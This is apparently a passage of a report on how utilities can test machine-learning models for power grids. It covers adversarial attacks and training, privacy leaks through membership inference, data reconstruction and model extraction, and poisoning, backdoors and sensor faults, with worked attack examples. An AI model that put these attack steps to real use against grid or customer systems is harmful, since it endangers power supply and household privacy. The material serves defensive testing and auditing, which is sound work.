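Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked inputs, raised accuracy under attack from 20 per cent or less to about 95 per cent. Li and colleagues reported that accuracy fell by no more than 5 percentage points.

The 95 per cent may overstate how well the model resists attacks. The paper's conclusion presents it as a minimum, but the results give it as an average over three attacks, so the model may have done worse against one of them. The researchers also describe mixing attacked and clean samples, then splitting the mixture into training and test sets. If they did not create new attacks after training, the score measures resistance only to attacks aimed at the old model. An attacker who knew the new model could search for its remaining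 weaknesses.

The data were also less certain than the accuracy suggests. The researchers first classed 1,150 of the 2,040 original simulations as undecidable, then used an algorithm to label them stable or unstable. They used another model to generate artificial samples, bringing the total to 10,000. Without these two steps, the same network was only 63.9 per cent accurate on clean data. The study is good evidence that a very accurate grid model can fail under attack, but weaker evidence that adversarial training would work as well in a real control centre as it did here.

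#### The missing black-box attacks

Li and colleagues left out black-box attacks, arguing that they need many queries and are therefore inefficient and easy to detect. This is plausible for a stability model inside a control centre, where an outsider may have no way to send queries, but less convincing for power systems in general. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) reports that companies increasingly run load forecasters on cloud platforms, where attackers can query them without entering a utility's internal network.

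An attacker does not always need to query the target model. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that inputs designed to fool one model often fool others, even if the models have different designs or training data. An attacker could therefore train a substitute model on similar data and use it to prepare the attack. Li and colleagues' grey-box tests may cover part of this threat, because they used alternative models to create some attacks.

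Black-box attacks are also a useful check on white-box results, because some defences hide or distort the gradient without removing the underlying weakness. PGD may then fail because its directions are poor, while a gradient-free attack succeeds. Anand and Pappas's result shows that a gradient-free attack can beat a badly tuned gradient attack even on a forecaster. Li and colleagues' case for adversarial training would be stronger if the trained model had also withstood a gradient-free attack.

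Their study also tests one model on its own, but a utility may feed one model's output into another. The University of Arkansas's *DOE Funds U of A Research to Safeguard the AI* (2026) describes a planned toolkit for finding weaknesses in chains of connected grid models. The Department of Energy has selected the project for a $750,000 award under the Genesis Mission.

### Adversarial training and its limits

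Adversarial training adds the search for attacks to the training process. Mądry and colleagues express its aim as

min over *θ* of the average of [max over *δ* of *L(θ, x + δ)*]

where *θ* stands for the model's parameters and the average covers the training examples. The inner part finds the worst allowed change to each example, usually with PGD. The outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on those altered examples. Developers repeat both parts many times, because an attack that worked on an earlier version of the model may no longer be the worst one.

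In Goodfellow and colleagues' work on handwritten digits, the method reduced a neural network's error rate on FGSM attacks from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86 and 91 per cent, so noise was a poor substitute for attacks in training, as it is in testing.

A model often becomes more robust by responding less to its inputs, which can make it less accurate. Suppose adversarial training changes the first invented forecaster from 300 + 8*t* + 0.6*y* to 360 + 6*t* + 0.6*y*. The two agree at 30 °C, and the worst attack on the new one causes an error of 12 MW instead of 14 MW. But if the old formula was right, the new forecaster's prediction is 10 MW too low at 35 °C, even when nobody is attacking.

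Adversarial training also prepares a model only for the kinds of attack its developers included. Zografopoulos and colleagues warn that the model stays fixed after training, while an attacker can study it for a long time and adapt. They favour defences that keep changing, for example by using several detection models or slightly altering the electrical properties of power lines, so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date.

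#### Livermore's 2024 study

Two years before Mjölnir launched, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) studied how much adversarial training could improve with more computing power and data. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, such as horses, ships and frogs. The attacker could change each pixel's colour values by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

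The researchers trained models with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images of varying quality. They then fitted scaling laws, equations that predict a model's robustness from its size and from the amount and quality of its training data. These showed that earlier researchers had often trained overly large models on too little data. With a better balance between model size and data, and a final training run on 500 million samples, Livermore's best model classified 73.71 per cent of attacked images correctly, about 3 percentage points above the previous record. It classified 93.68 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

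The scaling laws also predicted that robustness would level off near 90 per cent, however much computing power developers used. Even matching human performance would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Adversarial training already required a lot of computing power, because the usual ten-step attack adds many calculations to each round of training.

To understand the predicted limit, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best model had classified wrongly. They judged 727 invalid because the attack had made the original object unclear or made the image look like something else. The researchers estimated that people would classify about 90 per cent of all the attacked images correctly, close to the predicted limit. This estimate is rough because there were only three human judges, all from the team.

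Grid tests can have a similar problem. If the perturbation limit is large enough, an attacker can make the measurements of one kind of fault identical to those of another. No model given only those measurements could then classify both correctly. A low score in such a test may result more from the chosen limit or the available sensors than from a weakness in the model.

Models appear to have improved little on this image test since the Livermore study. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 models from the same test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The most robust model correctly classified 75.28 per cent of attacked images, less than 2 percentage points above Livermore's result, and 93.6 per cent of unaltered images. The models date from 2018 to 2024, so the comparison does not cover newer methods.

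Bunzel also measured how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet, a larger and more varied set of images, the gap was 8.5 points. A utility can't see this loss if a developer reports only the robust model's clean accuracy, so it should ask for the ordinary model's as well.

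These percentages do not apply to energy models, which have different inputs and attackers. Anand and Pappas found that adversarial training reduced forecasting models' average error under attack by up to 10 per cent. This benefit is much smaller than the one in the voltage study, although forecast error and classification accuracy are not directly comparable.

No public source shows that Mjölnir uses the methods from Livermore's 2024 study. Livermore says its internal research programme paid for that work. The Department of Energy's announcement of the testbed describes ways to evaluate uploaded models but does not mention retraining them.

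## Testing whether a model reveals private data

Some attackers try to get information out of a model instead of making it give a wrong answer. The Department of Energy wrote that Mjölnir lets users "quantify how vulnerable the model is to manipulation and leaked information". The department did not define a leak or explain how the platform measures one. The three main tests researchers use for leaks are membership inference, reconstruction of the training data, and model extraction, which means copying a model through its answers.

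A forecasting model trained on smart-meter readings may reveal information about individual homes. *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy* (Zhang and Mustafa, 2026) explains that software can work out from a home's total consumption which appliances people use and when. *The Impact of Temporal Granularity on Socio-Demographic Inference from Household Load Profiles* (Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues, 2026) warns that insurers or landlords could use such data to judge a household's wealth. Removing customers' names is not enough to protect their privacy. *Unique in the Smart Grid* (Voyez, Allard and colleagues, 2025) found that five consecutive readings could identify, on average, more than 90 per cent of households in a dataset of 2.5 million.

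An industrial customer's records may show when a plant changes shifts or stops a production line. A stability model might reveal which lines connect which substations. A vendor may worry most about someone copying the model itself.

### Membership inference

Membership inference can reveal private information even though the tester must already have the record. Suppose a utility trained a model only on customers who had fallen behind on their bills. Anyone who could show that a neighbour's readings were in the training data would learn that the neighbour had been in debt. NIST (2025) gives the similar case of a medical study of a rare disease, and notes that attackers can use membership inference as a step towards extracting data.

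The tester needs query access to the model and two sets of records from the same population, one from the training data and one from outside it. So a Mjölnir user would probably have to supply customer records as well as the model, under the confidentiality terms agreed before the upload.

In the simplest version of the test, the tester compares the model's forecast for each record with what the customer actually used. Training reduces the error on the training records, so the tester labels a record as a member of the training set if its error is below a threshold. This can mistake records that are easy to predict, such as those of a warehouse that uses the same power all day, for records the model has seen.

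A better test uses shadow models, which the tester trains to imitate the target, some with the record and some without it. One such method, LiRA, calculates

score = *p*(*s* | record in training data) / *p*(*s* | record not in training data)

where *s* is the target model's error on the record. Each *p* comes from a normal distribution fitted to the shadow models' errors. Suppose that models trained on a bakery's record have an average error of 3 per cent on it and the others 6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1 point in both groups. If the target's error is 3 per cent, the score is e^4.5, or about 90, which is strong evidence of membership. If models predict the warehouse equally well with or without its record, its score is 1, which is no evidence at all.

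### How average accuracy can hide a leak

In another invented example, a tester has 1,000 customers whose data trained a model and 1,000 whose data did not. The tester tries a loose threshold and a strict one.

| Invented test | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Members labelled as members | 620 | 30 |
| Non-members labelled as members | 450 | 10 |
| Overall accuracy | 58.5% | 51% |
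| Share of "member" labels that are right | 57.9% | 75% |

The loose test correctly classifies 620 members and 550 non-members, or 1,170 of 2,000 people, which is not much better than guessing. The strict test is less accurate overall because it misses 970 members, but an attacker can be much more confident in the 40 labels it gives.

A more extreme model might reveal 20 members with certainty and nothing about the other 1,980 people. A tester who guessed at the rest would be right 50.5 per cent of the time on average. That figure would look reassuring even though those 20 customers would have no privacy.

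The 75 per cent figure also depends on having equal numbers of members and non-members. If the 1,000 members were among 100,000 customers, the strict threshold would wrongly flag about 990 people along with the 30 members, so only about 3 per cent of those flagged would be members. Researchers therefore often report the share of members found at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1 per cent. A Mjölnir user should ask for this figure as well as an average.

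### Why memorisation makes leaks worse

A model has memorised a record if it has learned details specific to that record instead of a pattern that many records share. Its error on the record is then unusually low, and membership tests check for this. The model may also reproduce those details when given part of the record.

Customers with unusual electricity use are the most exposed. A model can learn from thousands of homes that demand rises in the evening, but if only one bakery in the data starts its ovens at 3 a.m., the model can learn that pattern only from the bakery. Developers can't always prevent a model from memorising such data without losing accuracy. NIST cites research showing that some learning tasks require memorisation for near-optimal results.

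### A test on load forecasters

In *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025) tested membership inference on two neural-network forecasters, an LSTM and a newer design called N-HiTS. They used Portuguese electricity data from 2011 to 2014. In each of five runs, they trained the forecasters on data from 20 customers and tried to distinguish those customers from 20 others. The forecasters used 100 hours of consumption to predict the next 20 hours.

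The simulated attacker could query the model and knew its design and training method, but not its parameters. The 64 shadow models were trained on data from some of the customers under test in the stronger version of the attack, and only on data from other customers in the weaker version. The table gives the best result from several attacks.

| Members found | N-HiTS | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger attack, one record at a time | 6.7% | 4.8% |
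| Stronger attack, all of a customer's records | 73% | 38% |
| Weaker attack, one record at a time | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Weaker attack, all of a customer's records | 13% | 9% |

The single-record results are measured at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and the customer results at a rate of zero. Customers are easier to detect because each one has nearly 15,000 records, and the weak evidence from these records adds up. If 500 independent records each had a score of only 1.01, their combined score would be 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. The real records overlap, so they add less evidence than independent records would, but a test of single records can still badly understate the risk to a customer.

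A utility auditing its own model has the training data, so it can run the stronger attack. The weaker attack is closer to what most outsiders could do.

The customer results are imprecise. Each run had only 20 non-members, so a test that produced no false positives might produce some in a larger group. The 73 per cent figure also has a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points across runs. Detection fell as the researchers increased the number of training customers from 10 to 40, so a forecaster trained on many thousands of customers may leak much less about each one.

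Johansson and colleagues call the customers households, but most homes use far less electricity than these customers did. The study excluded customers with average hourly readings below 200. Even if each reading is the sum of four quarter-hourly values in kilowatts, every remaining customer averaged at least 50 kW, about 80 times the average home in Radovanovic and colleagues' Austrian data. The results are probably better evidence about businesses and large buildings than about homes.

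### Reconstruction of training data

In a reconstruction test, the tester tries to recover all or part of a training record and measures how close the result is to the original. The tester also needs a baseline, because most homes have similar daily patterns, so someone could guess part of a record even if the model leaked nothing.

In *Uncovering Memorization in Time-Series Imputation Models*, Taleb, Laurent and Gazeau (2026) studied models that fill gaps in meter data, using half-hourly readings from London homes. They began with a membership test, in which they removed a day from a month of readings, had the target model and a reference model fill the gap, and divided the target's error by the reference model's. A low ratio suggested that the target had trained on that month.

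The test was run on SAITS, a model trained on 3,340 series of readings and then fine-tuned on 1,113 private ones. It ranked a random member above a random non-member 90 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for a test based only on the target's error. Without the fine-tuning arrangement, the figure was 71 per cent. At a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, far looser than in the Portuguese study, the test found 75 per cent of the fine-tuned model's members.

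The researchers then hid 12 hours of readings and looked for consumption peaks in the model's reconstruction. Such peaks can show when people are at home or using a particular appliance.

| Model filling the gap | Real peaks found | Reported peaks that were real |
|---|---|---|
| SAITS, trained on the private data | 90% | 78% |
| Same design, trained on other data | 55% | 43% |

The second model shows how much an attacker could learn from general patterns, so the 35-point gap measures the leak better than the 90 per cent figure does. Even the gap may overstate the leak for a typical home, because Taleb and colleagues attacked only private records that their membership test had already detected.

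#### Reconstruction from training updates

Some utilities may hope to protect customers' privacy with federated learning, in which each meter trains a model on its own data and sends only updates to a central server. *TS-Inverse* (Meijer, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed that the server may be able to recover a meter's data from its updates.

A tiny invented model shows how. It predicts 0.4*x* + 0.3, where *x* is a home's last reading. The private reading is 3 kW and the next one is 2 kW, but the model predicts 1.5 kW. With squared error as the loss, the update contains two slopes:

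- for the constant 0.3: 2 × (1.5 − 2) = −1
- for the weight 0.4: −1 × 3 = −3

The server divides −3 by −1 and gets the private reading, 3 kW. It puts this into the model to get the 1.5 kW prediction, then calculates 1.5 − (−1)/2 = 2 kW, the next reading.

Larger models usually require a search. The tester starts with made-up readings, calculates the update they would produce, and adjusts the readings until that update matches the real one. Meijer and colleagues assumed that the server knew the model's parameters and training settings and had similar data from elsewhere. They measured error on a scale from 0, a perfect reconstruction, to 2. They obtained these results with one neural-network design, before adding further aids to the search.

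| Records in each update | Portuguese data: past / future readings | London data: past / future readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.081 / almost 0 | 0.208 / almost 0 |
| 2 | 0.471 / 0.095 | 0.278 / 0.244 |
| 4 | 0.554 / 0.131 | 0.777 / 0.539 |

Combining records in each update made reconstruction harder but did not reliably prevent it. In a separate comparison with four Portuguese records per update, applying limits learned from similar data to the reconstruction reduced the error for past readings from 0.515 to 0.144. The reconstruction test requires the training updates as well as the finished model. The Department mentions only uploading models, so a utility may have to run the test elsewhere.

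### Model extraction

*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) lists what a tester needs to copy a model: permission to query it, valid inputs, enough queries, visible answers and a computer on which to build the copy. The tester measures how closely the copy's answers match the original's on new inputs, and how many queries the copying took. A tester who has the full model file must not use it during the attack, or the result will be a poor guide to what an outsider could do.

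Simple models are easy to copy. Take the earlier invented forecaster, 300 + 8*t* + 0.6*y*, where *t* is the temperature and *y* is yesterday's load. An attacker who knows that the formula is linear, but not its three numbers, needs only three queries:

| Temperature | Yesterday's load | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 30 °C | 900 MW | 1,080 MW |
| 31 °C | 900 MW | 1,088 MW |
| 30 °C | 910 MW | 1,086 MW |

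Suppose an attacker queries a linear load forecaster and finds that one extra degree raises the forecast by 8 MW, and 10 MW of extra load yesterday raises it by 6 MW. The attacker can then work out the model's constant term, 300 MW. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) calls this an equation-solving attack. For a neural network, attackers more often train a substitute on the target's answers. They can use fewer queries by choosing inputs on which the substitute is least certain. A forecaster reveals more per query than a classifier that returns only a label, because its answers are numbers.

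NIST reports that extracting an exact copy of a model is impossible in general, and that even building one with identical behaviour can require an impractical amount of computation. A close approximation may be enough for a thief, though, and some models are easier to copy. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) presents attacks that perfectly reproduce the behaviour of models built from decision trees. The attacks use counterfactual explanations, which tell a user how an input would have to change to get a different answer. A vendor that adds these explanations to help operators trust a model may also make it easier to steal.

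An attacker can also use the copy as the substitute model for preparing an evasion attack.

### Defences and what they cost

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a result. A randomised training method *M* has this property if

Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) is in *S*]

for every set of possible results *S* and every pair of datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ only in one person's data. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. The formula also limits membership inference, because the share of members found can be at most e^ε times the false-positive rate. If ε is 1 and the false-positive rate is 1 per cent, a test can find at most 2.7 per cent of members.

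In practice, developers often choose a much larger ε to preserve accuracy. NIST gives 19.61 for the 2020 US census. At that value e^ε is about 330 million, so the formula sets no useful limit on membership inference. The actual leak may still be small, so NIST also recommends measuring it with attacks. One way is to plant artificial records in the training data and check whether the model reveals them.

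*Privacy-Preserving Analytics for Smart Meter (AMI) Data* (2025) describes adding random noise to hourly consumption figures, which protects privacy but makes published totals less accurate. Suppose 500 homes use 600 kW in total and one home can change this by at most 10 kW. With ε = 1 and standard Laplace noise, the average error is 10 kW, or 1.7 per cent. Privacy losses add up across releases, so if the utility publishes 24 hourly totals and wants ε to be 1 for the whole day, the average error for each hour rises to 240 kW, or 40 per cent.

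For a trained model, developers usually limit each record's effect on an update (clipping) and then add noise. Johansson and colleagues tested this on N-HiTS with the Portuguese data, using their strongest single-record attack.

| Training method | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Increase in average forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.12% | – |
| Clipping only | 5.69% | 3.5% |
| Clipping and noise at 0.8 | 4.91% | 10.6% |
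| Clipping and noise at 1.0 | 3.26% | 18.9% |

The most private version cut detection by more than half, but made forecasts about 19 per cent less accurate. The researchers gave no value for ε and did not repeat the attack that combines all of a customer's records. This matters because a guarantee for one record weakens as a customer contributes more records. If ε is 1 for each record, a customer with nearly 15,000 records has an ε of nearly 15,000, which is no protection. A utility should ask whether a vendor's guarantee covers a record or a customer.

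Differential privacy protects training data, not the model, so it does not guarantee protection against extraction. Less precise outputs can make copying harder. If the invented forecaster rounded its answers to the nearest 10 MW, each could be off by up to 5 MW, and the three queries above would give the wrong formula. But the attacker could compare temperatures that are further apart. With yesterday's load at 900 MW, the forecasts at −5 °C and 35 °C are 800 and 1,120 MW, which rounding does not change, and the difference of 320 MW over 40 degrees again gives 8 MW per degree.

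Coarser data may also protect households less than expected. Radovanovic and colleagues tried to predict eight traits, such as home ownership and having a sauna, from a week of meter readings. Predictions were about as accurate with hourly readings as with 15-minute ones, and about as accurate with weekly readings as with daily ones. Accuracy fell more between hourly and daily readings, but daily totals are of little use to a utility that needs hourly forecasts. The study tested meter data, not model outputs, so it is only indirect evidence about coarser forecasts.

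Query limits do not reduce a model's accuracy, though they may inconvenience planners who need to run many scenarios. They work best against attacks that need thousands of answers, and no practical limit would stop the three-query attack on the invented forecaster. NIST also warns that determined attackers can get around query limits.

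## Testing compromised data and failed parts, and the effects on the grid

Mjölnir's third announced output concerns how a model performs "when failures or compromises occur". The Department of Energy also wants the testbed to show how attacks affect energy applications, but it has not published how it measures either. Researchers elsewhere have developed tests for both, though these may differ from Mjölnir's.

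### Poisoned training data

Operators often retrain a model on recent data as equipment and demand change. Each retraining gives an attacker who can alter the data another chance to poison the model. NIST describes such an attack on intrusion detectors for industrial control systems. The attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while the operator collects training data. The detector learns to treat those signals as normal and later misses the real attack.

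A simpler method is label flipping, in which the attacker labels some fault recordings as normal or some normal ones as faults. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) includes a test that flips 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the training labels at random, so the attacker needs no knowledge of the model. Testers train one model on the original labels and another on the altered ones, then compare their accuracy.

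Poisoning that makes a model worse at everything usually shows up in standard accuracy figures, according to NIST. Poisoning aimed at a few chosen cases may not show up there, and NIST considers it especially hard to defend against.

A poisoning test requires the training data and training software as well as the finished model, so a utility should ask whether Mjölnir can run one.

### Backdoors

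A backdoor is a hidden response that a model learns from tampered data. The attacker adds a distinctive pattern, called a trigger, to some training examples and pairs it with the wrong answer. The trained model works normally on inputs without the trigger, but gives the attacker's answer when the trigger appears. An outside company that trains a model for a utility could also build in a backdoor directly.

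Suppose an attacker has trained a fault classifier to output "no fault" whenever a small ripple appears in the voltage. Testers compare it with a clean version of the same classifier.

| Invented test | Clean classifier | Backdoored classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Right on 1,000 ordinary recordings | 970 (97.0%) | 968 (96.8%) |
| Right on 200 recordings of faults with the trigger | 194 (97%) | 20 (10%) |

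Ordinary validation covers only the first row, where the models differ by two recordings. Chance typically moves an accuracy score based on 1,000 recordings by about half a percentage point. With separate test sets, the testers would need about 60,000 recordings for each model to be reasonably confident that a drop of 0.2 points was real. Even a real drop could have come from harmless retraining.

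The testers could fill in the second row only because they knew the trigger. In practice they would have to search for it, for example by looking for a small pattern that changes the model's answer to "no fault" on many recordings. They could also look for unusual groups of training examples or inspect the model's internal workings.

None of these methods is reliable enough to rule out a backdoor. NIST reports that most were designed for image classifiers with fixed triggers, and that cleaning the training data works less well when the attacker has poisoned only a small part of it. NIST also cites research showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. A utility therefore also needs records of where its training data came from and who could change the data.

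#### Two energy studies

Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, put a backdoor in a fault detector for a simulated distribution network with 123 connection points. On clean data, the backdoored model was 84 per cent accurate, compared with 87 per cent for the clean one. The attack worked with 10 per cent of the training data altered, and became more effective as that share rose. A utility that had bought only the backdoored model would not see the 3-point drop in accuracy, because it would have no clean model to compare it with.

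Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, traced how a backdoor affected grid operation. Their models forecast a day of output from solar panels and other small energy resources. The researchers used the forecasts to plan the operation of four simulated distribution networks, applied each plan to the real conditions in the data, and compared the result with the best possible plan. The percentages below are the extra cost, or for voltage control the extra power losses and penalties, averaged over the four networks.

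| Task | Clean forecaster | Backdoored forecaster with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 11.0% | 87.3% |
| Economic dispatch | 1.3% | 18.5% |
| Combined scheduling, including electric vehicles | 3.1% | 27.8% |

Without the trigger, the backdoored model's average forecast error was only 4 to 6 per cent higher than the clean model's on three networks and 16 per cent higher on the smallest. Two anomaly detectors were little better than chance at identifying the poisoned data.

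In one case, the backdoored model predicted too much solar power. The battery did not charge enough in advance, so the network had to buy electricity at peak prices and interrupt vehicle charging. When the researchers assumed that the operator could not limit charging, the software found no workable plan. On average, though, voltages left the permitted range less than 1 per cent of the time in all three tasks, so most of the measured damage was economic.

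Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know the model's design or training details. But their method trains the forecaster and the trigger together, which a dishonest supplier could do more easily than an outsider who can only tamper with data. The study is therefore stronger evidence about the risk of buying a model than about the risk of collecting data from exposed meters.

### Failures without an attacker

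Grid data are often missing or wrong because of faulty equipment or transmission errors, as *Accurate Data-Based State Estimation from Power Loads Inference in Electric Power Grids* (2026) explains. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (2026) notes that a power interruption can remove a whole block of a sensor network at once, so a test that removes sensors one by one may be too easy.

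A model still needs a value for each missing input, and the choice of value can matter more than the failure itself. Suppose again that the invented load forecaster, 300 + 8*t* + 0.6*y*, is exactly right, on a day when the temperature (*t*) is 34 °C and yesterday's load (*y*) was 900 MW.

| Invented weather data | Temperature used | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 34 °C | 1,112 MW | 0 |
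| Stale, stuck at an earlier reading | 30 °C | 1,080 MW | −32 MW |
| Missing, replaced by the monthly average | 27 °C | 1,056 MW | −56 MW |
| Missing, replaced by zero | 0 °C | 840 MW | −272 MW |

Operators would probably notice the last forecast. The stale reading causes a smaller error but is harder to spot, because 30 °C is a plausible summer temperature. Testers should check whether the system looks at the time of each reading as well as its value.

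#### Lost measurements in a fault classifier

In *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization*, Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues (2025) tested two neural networks on 9,022 simulated faults, one that identified the type of fault and one that estimated its position along the line. Eight relays supplied the current and voltage in each of the three phases of the power supply. The first network was scored by F1, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms and runs from 0 to 1 (perfect).

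| Data lost | Fault type: F1 score | Fault position: average error, as share of line length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 7.8% |
| All voltage measurements | 0.99 | 13.4% |
| All current measurements | 0.99 | 20.6% |
| One of the three phases | 0.85–0.87 | About 9.8% |
| All measurements for 20 milliseconds | About 0.99 | About 7.5% |

The two models depended on different data. On a 50 km line, losing the current measurements would increase the average position error from about 4 km to 10 km, so a repair crew would have much more line to search. Losing a phase mattered more for identifying the type of fault, probably because the model compares the phases with each other. Losing a whole substation raised the position error to between 9.2 and 15.9 per cent, depending on the substation.

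It is unclear whether Oelhaf and colleagues retrained the models for each kind of data loss, but the score barely changed without any current measurements, which suggests that they did. If so, the results show how well a model can work when its developers know in advance which data will be missing. A model that suddenly loses those data in service could do worse.

#### Faulty sensors in forecasting

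Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, simulated eight kinds of sensor fault, including drift, noise, stuck readings, missing data and timing errors. They tested forecasters on four datasets, two of them from the energy sector: a wind turbine's output and readings from an electricity transformer. They measured each model's sensitivity as

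degradation = (mean squared error with the fault) / (mean squared error without it)

and reported the highest value across the eight faults. For example, a simple method that repeats the turbine's last reading had an error of 0.389 on clean data and 0.514 under its worst fault, a degradation of 1.32.

The most accurate model on clean data was often not the best with faulty sensors. On the transformer data, one model had the lowest error on clean data, another degraded least, and a third had the lowest error under its worst fault. A utility choosing a forecaster should ask for all three figures, since a poor model can show little degradation because its error on clean data was already high.

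Adversarial training reduced degradation on the wind-turbine data, where random noise did the most harm. It increased degradation on a road-traffic dataset, where missing or stuck readings mattered more. A model trained to resist attacks may therefore still need separate training for communication failures. Windmann and colleagues simulated only one fault at a time and chose severity levels to allow comparison between datasets. They advise checking the results against faults recorded in the system where the model will run.

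#### Warnings and fallbacks

A good model shows its users when its inputs are unreliable. It can do this by forecasting a range as well as a single value. The invented forecaster might normally predict 1,080 MW with a 90 per cent range of 1,060 to 1,100 MW. If its weather data go missing, the range should widen. Testers can check whether actual demand still falls within the range about 90 per cent of the time during failures. Zografopoulos and colleagues recommend probabilistic forecasts partly because they can help reveal corrupted inputs.

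The system should then hand over to a fallback, such as a second weather provider, a simpler model or a human operator. Testers need to check the fallback too, because it can make the forecast worse. In the earlier invented example, a second provider that reports 33 °C would reduce the error from 32 MW to 8 MW. But a fallback that repeats yesterday's load of 900 MW would make the forecast 212 MW too low, a much larger error than the stale temperature causes.

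Uncertainty warnings are less useful against backdoors, because an attacker can train a model to give the wrong answer with high confidence. An independent check, such as a conventional relay that measures the same line, would be more useful.

### From a model error to a grid effect

To find out how much an error matters, testers can pass the model's output to a simulation of the decision that depends on it. For a load forecast, this is usually dispatch, the choice of which generators will run and how much each will produce. The test has four steps:

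1. Run the model on normal inputs and use its forecast to plan the dispatch.
2. Repeat this with attacked, missing or stale inputs.
3. Apply both plans to the demand that actually occurred, and calculate the resulting voltages and flows on the lines.
4. Compare the cost, the reserves used, any voltages or flows outside their limits, and the amount of load disconnected.

In the invented evasion attack, the load forecast was 14 MW too low. Suppose the utility has to buy the missing power for one hour at $120 per MWh, instead of the $40 it would have paid with a correct forecast. The attack costs

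14 MW × 1 hour × ($120 − $40) = $1,120

If the operator has 50 MW of reserve, it can cover the shortfall and still have 36 MW left, so no customer loses power. The attack succeeded against the model but had little effect on the grid.

The same error could matter much more in other conditions:

| Invented situation | Effect of the 14 MW error |
|---|---|
| It happens every hour for 30 days | The extra cost rises to $806,400 |
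| Replacement power costs $2,000 per MWh during a shortage | One hour costs an extra $27,440 |
| A generator failure has already used 40 MW of the reserve | The remaining reserve is 4 MW too small, so some customers may lose power |

The effect on the grid also depends on where the missing 14 MW is. If it is in a town served by a line that is already full, power from reserves elsewhere may not be able to reach the town. Testers should therefore include the hours when the grid is under most stress.

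#### After a blackout

Forecast errors are particularly dangerous while operators are restoring power. They reconnect customers in stages, often using small local generators that cannot increase their output quickly. Demand is also higher than usual at first, because many heaters and refrigerators start at once. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* describes this extra demand as

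*P(t)* = *P₀*(1 + *a*e^(−(*t* − *t₀*)/*τ*))

where *P₀* is normal demand, *a* is the initial increase, *t₀* is the time of reconnection and *τ* determines how quickly the increase fades. If a district normally uses 40 MW and *a* is 0.5, it needs 60 MW when power returns. An invented local generator that can supply 65 MW is just large enough. If the 60 MW forecast is 14 MW too low, actual demand is 74 MW and the plan fails by 9 MW.

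The study simulated attacks on weather inputs and tested the resulting restoration plans against actual demand. Some stages became impossible to carry out because the generators could not meet demand or change their output fast enough. This could leave critical customers without power.

#### Several false inputs at once

*Impact of Solar Integration on Grid Security* (2025) shows how errors can combine. In its simulated grid, which cost about $135,000 an hour to run, false solar data alone added $3,250 an hour and caused operators to disconnect 34 MW of load. False solar and load data together added $24,100 an hour and disconnected 126 MW. With stronger manipulation of the solar data, the figures rose to $40,200 and 234.9 MW. A utility that tests its solar and load forecasters separately could miss the combined effect.

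Such results depend on the simulation's assumptions about prices, reserves and how operators respond. A user comparing two models on Mjölnir would need to know that both were tested on the same simulated grid.

### Attacks on demand response

In demand response, customers use less electricity when it is expensive and more when it is cheap. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, published in July 2026, Kortmann and Cramer studied how much money a factory would lose if it planned production using electricity-price forecasts and an attacker altered the data behind them.

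#### The system and the attacks

The researchers trained a neural network on German electricity prices from 2023 and 2024, keeping November 2024 for the test. It predicted the next day's 24 hourly prices from the previous day's prices and from forecasts of demand, wind power and solar power. A scheduling program then chose how much electricity the factory would use each hour, to minimise

sum over the day of (forecast price × power used)

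The factory had to meet its daily production target and stay within limits on its power use, storage and speed of change. The researchers then calculated what the schedule would have cost at the real prices.

Both attacks were white-box evasion attacks that repeated FGSM in ten small steps. The untargeted attack pushed the price forecast as far as possible from its original values. The mirror attack was designed to invert the day's prices, so that expensive hours looked cheap. The researchers removed impossible changes, such as solar power at night.

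They set the perturbation limit as a multiple of each input's standard deviation. After looking at examples, they judged that a person might miss changes of up to 0.1 standard deviations but would probably notice larger ones.

#### Why the larger forecast error did less harm

The untargeted attack caused forecast errors two to three times as large as those from the mirror attack, but cost the factories much less. An invented example shows why. A factory needs 1 MW for any two of four hours, and the real prices are €40, €60, €80 and €100 per MWh.

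| Invented price forecast, € per MWh | Average error | Hours chosen | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 60, 80, 100 (correct) | €0 | 1 and 2 | €100 |
| −10, 10, 30, 50 (all too low) | €50 | 1 and 2 | €100 |
| 100, 80, 60, 40 (mirrored) | €40 | 3 and 4 | €180 |

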